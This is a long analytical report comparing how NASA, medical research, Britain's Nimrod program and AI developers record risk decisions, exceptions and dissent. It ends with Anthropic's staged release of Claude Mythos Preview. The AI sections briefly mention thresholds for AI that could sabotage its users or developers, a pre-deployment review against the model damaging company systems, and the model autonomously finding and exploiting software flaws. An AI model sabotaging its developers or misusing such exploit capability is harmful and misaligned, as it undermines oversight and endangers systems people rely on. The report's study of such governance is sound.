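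Exceptions are still normal under these rules. NASA calls adjusting requirements to fit a particular program "tailoring", and describes it as "both accepted and expected". But each program must complete a compliance matrix, a table showing whether it meets each requirement. The rulebook's version of the table also lists which organization can approve a waiver of each requirement. A separate directive, NPR 8715.3E, covers relief from safety and mission assurance requirements and is in effect until December 21, 2026.

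The rulebook has a stricter procedure for risks to human life. A technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the responsible manager must formally accept it. The people who will bear the risk, or someone who speaks for them, must also consent. Challenger's crew had no chance to weigh the risk of a cold launch because nobody told them about the teleconference.

At major decision points in a program, officials record the outcome in a decision memorandum, which the responsible officials sign. It sets out whether the program may proceed, the limits its managers must work within, how far they can change the plan without new approval, and any further actions. This is close to a full decision record, but it does not have to include the alternatives the officials rejected.

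NASA's procedure for objections is called formal dissent. NASA (2023) defines it, in a staff presentation, as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for higher managers to review. Under the rulebook, the two sides write a memo giving the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The memo goes to the next level of management, and the level above that gets a notice. Managers answer the dissenter in writing, and their answer goes into the program's records. The dissenter can appeal as far as the Administrator, and the rulebook's 2021 edition added a faster route.

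In January 1986, a memo of this kind would have put Boisjoly's objection in front of Aldrich, but only if somebody had filed it. Boisjoly wrote his protest in a notebook, and Rocha wrote one but didn't send it.

NASA has a policy of "no suppression or retribution" for people who disagree. Employees quoted it in Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, a 2025 letter to the interim Administrator. They wrote that staff across the agency had raised concerns about recent actions but were still under pressure to carry out harmful measures. Their complaints concerned the whole agency rather than a spacecraft, but they suggest that some staff doubted whether the ordinary way to raise dissent worked.

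The two lines have also become less clearly separated at the top. ExecutiveGov reported that, under a 2026 reorganization, NASA's associate administrator also serves as its chief engineer. The associate administrator's office is responsible for the program rulebook and approves programs' high-level requirements. An engineer with a dispute might therefore find the same person at the top of both lines, but could still appeal to the Administrator. Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (February 2026) reported that NASA's safety advisory panel had stressed the importance of strong and independent technical authority.

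### Artemis II: a known fault and a changed flight path

After Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, NASA faced a decision like the one about the O-rings. The Orion capsule's heat shield came back with pieces missing. The shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away evenly during reentry. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) listed the shield among the anomalies that posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew". NASA had already built the shield for Artemis II, the program's first flight with astronauts, and decided in December 2024 to use it.

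Berger (2026), in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*, described the evidence after sitting in on a three-hour review at NASA Headquarters. Engineers had found that the heat shield material, Avcoat, was impermeable, so gas became trapped inside and cracked it. They planned a steeper return that would cut heating from 14 minutes to 8, and their models and heating tests predicted much less cracking. A test in 2019 had hinted at the problem, but officials said the result had been ambiguous and had not raised much alarm at the time.

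The engineers also tested what would happen if they were wrong. They assumed that large pieces of the shield had come off completely, and they exposed the composite layer beneath to high energies for 10 seconds to 10 minutes. They concluded that the capsule would stay intact and the crew would survive. Thiokol's erosion limits had not covered the equivalent case, a first O-ring that failed to seal.

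Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield engineer, objected to flying what he called "the worst version" of the shield and relying on a workaround. Berger thought Camarda had softened by the end of the review. According to Behind the Black's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*, Camarda rejected that account and compared NASA's reasoning to its reasoning before the two Shuttle accidents. Another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, had been reluctant to fly on Orion but changed his mind after the review, though KQ2 quoted him calling Orion's "a deviant heat shield."

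Camarda's comparison is partly justified, because NASA was again flying with a part that had not performed as designed, and the schedule was part of the reason. When Berger asked why NASA had not used the improved shield meant for Artemis III, Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator, said the two capsules were too different to swap easily. He added that NASA was trying to make progress "as quickly as we can".

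But NASA spent more than two years looking for the cause of the damage, changed the flight path, and redesigned the material for the next mission. The Artemis II crew, some of whom had been skeptical, came to accept the plan. Mulloy had stopped calling erosion an anomaly because he expected it, whereas the Artemis engineers still considered their shield flawed and could explain what they had done about it.

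Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and returned its four astronauts safely. One safe flight is very weak evidence about the chance of a disaster. The condition of the heat shield is better evidence, because the engineers had predicted it. Lausson (2026), in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*, reported that NASA counted 9 damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I. In October, NASA (2026) concluded that the shield had performed as expected.

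The public part of the record was much weaker. Berger recounts that NASA went nearly a year and a half without revealing how serious the damage was, until its Inspector General published close-up photographs. NASA asked an independent team to check its work, but heavily redacted the team's report before releasing it. Much of the data came out only at the January 2026 review, where the two invited reporters could not quote the participants directly. The decision may be fully traceable inside NASA, but an outsider could not have judged it for almost all of the time before launch.

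### Starliner: a test flight with an unsolved problem

Boeing's Starliner capsule flew under the same rules, with a worse result. It carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 on its first crewed test. On the approach, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA later brought Starliner back empty. The astronauts had expected to be away for about eight days, but they came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

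An independent team finished its investigation in November 2025, and NASA published the 312-page report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the report's findings. Tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that the inquiries into those flights had often stopped before finding the direct cause, and had settled for a fix or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly".

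Two uncrewed test flights had revealed the thruster problem, but NASA then accepted the risk for the crewed flight. The investigators found that it had done so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", and had misrepresented how severe they were. As with the booster joint in 1982, officials had formally accepted a risk based on a description that left out the most serious part.

People could formally dissent throughout the mission, but many found it hard to disagree. In the investigators' 66 interviews, some people said they thought managers were lobbying for Starliner, and one compared arguing against them to "pushing a rock uphill". Others recalled yelling. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds that people berated safety engineers while their microphones were muted. The management meetings had no published agenda, so staff attended all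 of them in case one decided how the crew would return.

Some also felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Engineers had described the same reversal before both Shuttle accidents. This time NASA did what the doubters wanted and sent the astronauts home on another spacecraft. That was a sensible precaution. During Starliner's descent, a thruster on the crew capsule failed, leaving only one backup for that direction of movement. If the backup had failed too, anyone aboard would have died.

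NASA was also slow to classify the Starliner flight as a mishap. Federal rules class an accident that causes more than $2 million in damage as a Type A mishap, the most serious kind, which requires an independent investigation. Astronomy reports that Starliner's costs exceeded that threshold more than a hundredfold, but NASA did not initially declare a mishap. Isaacman blamed concern for the program's reputation. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety advisory panel, thought that declaring a mishap promptly after docking would have made it much clearer who had authority over the crew's return.

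NASA declared a Type A mishap on February 19, 2026, about 20 months after the launch. The investigators had wanted the classification partly so that the flight would enter NASA's mishap database, where later teams could find it.

Isaacman also required NASA to understand and correct the technical causes, fully qualify the propulsion system and carry out the appropriate recommendations before the next crewed flight, The Space Review reports. People could disagree about which recommendations are "appropriate", but the requirement to fully qualify the thrusters is clearer. Starliner's thrusters were not fully qualified before its 2024 flight, and NASA has now publicly committed to doing so. It made that commitment before choosing the next crew's launch date.

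## Do records made in advance change decisions in other fields?

NASA has run few crewed programs and changed many rules at once after each accident, so its history alone can't show whether conditions set in advance, like the one for Starliner's thrusters, change later decisions. Medicine offers better evidence, because researchers have compared results before and after a new requirement, across dozens of drug trials and more than 200,000 operations. By contrast, the written safety argument for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft was long, expensive and formally accepted, yet it missed the fault that destroyed one of the planes.

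### Deciding what counts as success before a trial

Companies usually test a new drug in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety and dose in a small group. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works in a larger group, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. Between phases, the company must decide whether the results justify exposing more people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also halt a trial, and a company cannot sell a new drug without the FDA's approval.

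Before a clinical trial starts, researchers write a protocol that sets out who may join, what treatment they will get and how to analyze the results. It names a primary outcome, the result that will decide whether the treatment worked. Researchers also enter the trial in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which a 1997 US law created. Kaplan and Irvin explain in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015) that the entry must give the trial's purpose, design, and primary and secondary outcomes. Anyone can later check whether the published paper reports the same outcomes.

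This matters because a useless drug will often seem to help with something if researchers measure many outcomes. Suppose they measure 20 independent outcomes. At the usual 5 percent threshold, each has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant benefit by luck and the same chance of showing harm. The chance of at least one lucky benefit is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40 percent. Real outcomes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but researchers who pick their main outcome after seeing the data still have a good chance of finding an apparent benefit.

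In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug. An independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians can see the results during the trial and recommend stopping if the drug is doing harm, if it clearly works, or if the trial no longer has much chance of giving a useful answer. The board needs to agree on its thresholds for stopping beforehand, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5 percent threshold would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

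Stopping a trial early can also leave other benefits undetected. Researchers ended PREVENT, a trial of a treatment for recurring blood clots, when they saw that the treatment worked. Kaplan and Irvin note that a full follow-up might have shown that it also reduced deaths.

### Fewer successful heart trials after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, 2 (8 percent) did. One trial in each group found harm. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

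The later trials' other results are the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 found significant benefits on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to present those benefits as their main results, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

The drop also appears among trials that counted deaths, strokes, heart attacks or similar events. In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 7 of the 14 early trials of this kind showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. So the drop isn't explained by differences in what the trials measured, though early trials often tracked blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve more easily than survival.

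Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Tougher comparisons are unlikely to be the reason, because about 60 percent of trials in both periods used a placebo. Industry funding should have pushed the later results toward success. However, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators started most of the earlier ones.

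A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from these changes, because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was. Twelve of the 25 later trials also received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. They registered before they published, but they could not have registered there before they began. Their protocols may have fixed the outcomes in time, or the researchers may have had some room to choose them. Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot show cause and effect.

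Their 8 percent is also not typical of large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials and found that 33, just over a quarter, significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. These trials also tended to give less favorable results than earlier, smaller trials. The heart trials show a similar pattern, since the FDA had already approved the treatments they tested. Success at an early stage is therefore weak evidence that a treatment will succeed in a larger trial that measures a different outcome.

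### The same checklist in eight hospitals and in 101

A surgical checklist is a much smaller commitment. The hospital decides in advance what a team must confirm, and the team confirms it aloud during each operation. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight cities, including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Teams paused before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room for checks such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges.

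Many hospitals then adopted checklists. Ontario's health ministry announced that from July 2010 hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months after.

| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario, 101 hospitals |
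|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The small fall in Ontario's death rate could easily have been chance. The odds of death were 9 percent lower with the checklist, but the margin of error ran from 20 percent lower to 3 percent higher. A modest benefit is possible, but deaths almost certainly did not fall by half.

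Ontario's hospitals may have completed the form without doing the checks properly. They reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. *The Hospitalist* ran remarks from an editorial on the study, written by Lucian Leape of Harvard for the New England Journal of Medicine, under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for those patients but did not fall for the others. Staff may be more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, though, when the patient is already in more danger, so the Dutch figures probably exaggerate the benefit.

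The two groups of hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In the eight-hospital study, the researchers told each hospital where its care was falling short, visited it and helped train the staff. Nearly all of Ontario's hospitals ran some kind of education program, but the province did not require formal team training. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach suggested that a mandate may not work as well as a checklist that hospitals develop themselves.

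Alternatively, the original study may have overstated the effect. People often work more carefully when they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the result, but all the teams could have known about the study even when no observer was present.

The figures for individual hospitals are mixed evidence that complications fell because staff followed safety steps more often. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30 to 96 percent, and infections at the site of surgery fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. The better use of antibiotics could plausibly have reduced the infections. At another hospital, in a rich country, staff already carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked for 94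 percent of patients. That figure did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The new team briefings may have helped, or staff may have been responding to the attention.

Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, because about 60 percent went home the same day, compared with under 10 percent in the earlier study. This explains Ontario's lower death rates but not the lack of a clear improvement. Among patients who stayed in the hospital, the death rate went from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, which was also not a significant change. The earlier study had found no significant fall in deaths at its four hospitals in rich countries either, where the rate went from 0.9 to 0.6 percent. Expecting a large reduction in deaths in Canada was therefore an optimistic extrapolation from the start.

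### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The Ministry of Defence hired BAE Systems to write it. Charles Haddon-Cave led the government's inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In passages that the London Review of Books quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*, he wrote that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers".

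Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that 40 percent of the risks in the Nimrod safety case had not been properly closed or reduced, including the one that killed the crew. Officials still signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. The people who maintained and flew the aircraft could have told the contractor how it behaved after decades of wear and modification.

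According to the summary of the review into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work was a "tickbox" exercise (reprinted by Parallel Project Training in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) counted 12 similarities between the organizational causes of this accident and those of the loss of Columbia, including optimism based on past success.

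Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases often gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, as NASA's waiver lists had done. He thought consultants padded the safety cases to justify their invoices and give the documents a "thud factor". Auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. Years earlier, a former railway inspector had told a British rail inquiry that auditors were chasing paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

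BAE Systems accepted responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologized in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

This was one accident, and inquiries rarely examine aircraft that have not crashed. Some safety cases may have led engineers to find and fix dangerous faults without outsiders hearing about it. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly and recommended keeping them. He wanted them to be shorter, written inside the armed forces with a major role for maintainers and operators, and renamed "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming an aircraft was safe. Britain's military still uses safety cases for its aircraft, and its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the mistakes in the Nimrod case and others like it.

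### Who checks, and who can stop

Ontario's results suggest that fixing criteria in advance is not enough. Most of its hospitals used the same published checklist, and their teams knew which steps to confirm. But Urbach and colleagues report that hospitals typically relied on their own staff, often an operating-room nurse, to judge whether a team had completed the checklist. The ministry then published the figures, which gave hospitals a reason to report high ones. In the eight-hospital study, each site had a full-time data collector with no clinical duties there, who tracked complications and deaths as well as safety steps. That person had less reason to overstate completion and a better chance of noticing if the checklist was not working.

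A clinical trial's monitoring board is even more independent. Its members should have no stake in the drug, and they see results that the researchers running the trial cannot. The public registry lets outsiders check what the researchers report.

The Nimrod's safety case also had a second reader, QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser. The ministry still accepted the document with little challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A firm rule that no catastrophic hazard could remain open would have given QinetiQ a clear reason to object and the ministry a reason to reject the safety case. Marshall had a similar rule for the O-rings, but the manager who applied it could also lift it.

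A reader who finds a problem also needs a way to stop the work. A trial's sponsor or regulator can end it on the board's advice. The Nimrods were already in service while BAE Systems wrote the safety case, so they could fly without waiting for a favorable answer. A surgical team can postpone the first cut if something is wrong, but neither checklist study counted how often teams did so.

Of these cases, the clinical trials most clearly had independent checking and the power to stop, and their results changed the most. But this is a pattern across a few very different cases, and nobody varied one feature at a time. Kaplan and Irvin also counted successful results rather than lives saved, so their figures suggest that declaring outcomes in advance makes it harder to claim success, not that it makes patients safer.

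Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no randomized trial had shown that surgical checklists work, although researchers could randomly assign whole hospitals to use them or not. Such a trial could also randomize who checks the lists, using the hospital's own staff at some sites and outsiders at others. That would show how much of any benefit comes from the checklist and how much from the person checking it.

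## How do AI developers record the decision to widen a trial?

Unlike a drug trial's monitoring board, which has no stake in the drug, an AI developer usually chooses the tests, judges the results and decides for itself whether to open a model to more people. Outsiders depend on what the company publishes, mainly its safety framework, the model's system card and its announcements. The company may also hold unpublished minutes, memos and objections. Marshall's entries on the O-ring launch constraint sat in a database for months before investigators learned to ask for them. So an AI developer may have recorded the decision-maker and any dissent in its own files, even if its public documents mention neither.

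### Who approves a release at Anthropic

Anthropic manages the most serious risks of its Claude models under a voluntary policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The main document under the policy is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's released models, plus any internal ones that could pose much greater risks than earlier models did.

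Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releases. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company accountable. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing the risks from Anthropic's models with those from other developers' models.

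In each report, Anthropic has to give its test results, describe its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it began using a risky model internally between two reports, it must also explain in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Nobody seems to have reviewed the 1983 O-ring waiver in this way during the 20 launches it covered.

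The policy handles dissent well inside the company but less well outside it. Internal feedback accompanies the Risk Report, so an objection like Roger Boisjoly's should reach the directors even if the chief executive rejects it. But the report itself does not have to include that feedback, so the public may see a conclusion without the arguments against it. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material was so sensitive.

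Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. Lawrence Mulloy had a similar combination of powers when he both imposed and lifted the O-ring constraint. Anthropic has limited the problem of one person holding these powers by letting staff report violations to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member.

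Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report, or if the Trust asks for a review. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of getting the report. By then the chief executive and the officer may already have acted on the report, though Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at it.

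About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not judge the results. Charles Haddon-Cave criticized this kind of audit after the Nimrod crash.

### Exceptions, and changes to the rules

NASA's managers needed a signed waiver before they could fly with an exception, and Anthropic has no equivalent. Its policy requires it to keep track of noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in a Risk Report and generally to disclose them in a later report, so outsiders might not hear of a departure until several months after it began.

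Changes to the policy itself are better documented. The chief executive and the officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the versions, with marked-up comparisons for half of them and a short explanation of what changed.

In an October 2024 entry in the log, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy during the first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought the deadline led to rushed tests. In another area, its tests had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for, so it changed the policy to reflect what the tests could do. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and the three-day delay surely did. Still, it had missed a limit and then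 loosened it, as Marshall had done with erosion. Unlike Marshall, Anthropic published both the miss and the new limit, so anyone can judge whether the change was reasonable.

The same revision removed something closer to an exit criterion. Anthropic had specified in advance which tests would show that a model was too capable for its current safeguards. It now requires an argument that the model is far enough from the danger level. Anthropic's reasons were that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand and that fixed tests could miss new dangers. But a company can then pick its evidence after testing, which trial registration is meant to stop drug researchers from doing.

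Anthropic sets a measure in advance for some of its safety projects. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027. Anthropic declared success on October 6, after a comparison with reward programs that had run from April to September. The page still shows the original wording, the target date and Anthropic's "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. This resembles registering a clinical trial, although Anthropic judged its own result. It could also have released models if it had failed, since it calls these goals public targets and not hard commitments.

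### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a much stricter commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

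On February 24, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite that dropped this promise. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while the others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

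The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it contains two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it has contained the risk as well as they have. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, which Anthropic concedes it often won't.

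Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected to the argument about competition. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he told Axios that AI companies had stalled regulation for years and so helped create the race they now gave as an excuse. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

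*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the rewrite. It argues that many of the benefits of such policies never depended on "ironclad" commitments. Governments can more easily require a safeguard once several developers use it or agree that it is important. GovAI's analysis partly supports this by describing the companies' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

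Tegmark and the post's author may both be right, since a policy can help lawmakers even if the company that wrote it should have lobbied harder for a law. The rewrite both hurt and helped traceability. An outsider could have caught a breach of the old promise fairly easily, by noticing that a dangerous model lacked the required protections. Now the outsider has to assess Anthropic's reasoning about risks, benefits and competitors, but Anthropic has to publish that reasoning, which gives its critics more to examine.

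### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews internal reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend a release, stronger protections or a delay, but top management makes the final decision. The company publishes its findings for each major model. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI's risk framework covers biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

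When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted stronger requirements for minimizing risks and clearer guidance on how to evaluate, govern and disclose them. But *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that, under the revision, OpenAI might change its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the industry norm. It faced the same competitive problem as Anthropic but answered it with something more like a waiver, in which the rule stays in place and the company has to say publicly when it makes an exception.

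OpenAI has also used a cautious default. A short Bloomberg item reported in December 2025 that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Under that default, safety staff don't have to prove a danger before the company adds protections. Thiokol's engineers had that burden on the night before the Challenger launch.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Readers now have to follow two documents, and outside tools help only partly. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated service that tracks companies' policy pages, stores a fingerprint of every version. In August it detected a change to the new framework's page. OpenAI had only swapped a link in a list of featured articles,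 but ConductAtlas reported that the framework "now leads with" an article on cybersecurity.

Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised, Google DeepMind relied on internal committees. Once a model reached a capability level the framework defined as critical, Google could make it generally available only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. A committee can bring in more points of view than Anthropic's two approvers, but an investigator would need its minutes to find out who disagreed.

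### Claude Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organizations

Anthropic used such procedures when it released its Mythos models in 2026, widening access in steps over about eight months.

| Date in 2026 | New users | Limits or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's employees | A 24-hour review came first |
| April 7 | About 50 organizations | Defensive security work only |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
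| June 9 | The general public, through Claude Fable 5 | Another model answers sensitive questions |
| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify | Three tiers of access |

Early signs during training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic explained in the system card that it therefore held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting employees use an early version widely. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24. Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect the same day, but this does not show that one decision influenced the other.

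In testing, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic decided to give the model to organizations that could use it to repair important software. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations got access.

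Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its decision against a general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage their users or developers, and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low in the areas the policy covers, so it could apparently have released the model to everyone if it had followed only its written procedure. OpenAI's framework does cover cybersecurity, so a written rule would have applied to a similar model there.

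People on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what the footnote meant. In a discussion under *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one commenter objected to the view that the policy had "failed to gate this release" and thought Anthropic might simply have found a specific danger and limited access because of it. That is a fair reading of Anthropic's motives, and the company was more careful than its rules required. But because the restriction did not come from the policy, the policy set no conditions for lifting it.

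The system card openly describes weak points in the evidence. Anthropic reported that it had found oversights late in its evaluation, which had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. The model did so well on many of the most objective tests that they no longer revealed its limits, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and its staff's impressions. It said it was less confident than for any earlier model in one of its main conclusions, that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. NASA's top officials got no comparable account of doubts about the O-rings in February 1985.

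The card gives less detail about how people reached the decision. In the section on the release, Anthropic writes that "we decided" to limit access, but it describes no objections and no alternatives that it considered. According to another part of the card, the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how a new model affects the latest Risk Report, and Anthropic asks for internal feedback first. So if anyone objected, the company may well have the objection in writing.

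Anthropic also corrected the card on April 8 and April 14, according to the third-party wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*. Anyone who cites the card as evidence of what the company knew on April 7 therefore needs the original version.

### One week in June

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to release models of the same class eventually, once it had better safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less risky model from its Opus line. Starting with the less risky model was sensible, but Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards would have to work.

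Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, said that partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and that checking, reporting and repairing them now slowed the work more than finding them, because there were too many for people to handle. Anthropic still added about 150 organizations, many of them suppliers of power, water, health care or communications, even though each new partner would add to the backlog. It planned to help partners more with repairs, and it expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

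In the same post, Anthropic said that a general release would need very strong safeguards against misuse of the model's cyber abilities. It said that it had not yet developed them and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

Seven days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had initially considered such a model too dangerous to release. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, told its customers they could now use "Mythos-level capabilities" with strong safeguards. Anthropic gave the same model without those safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group that already had Mythos Preview.

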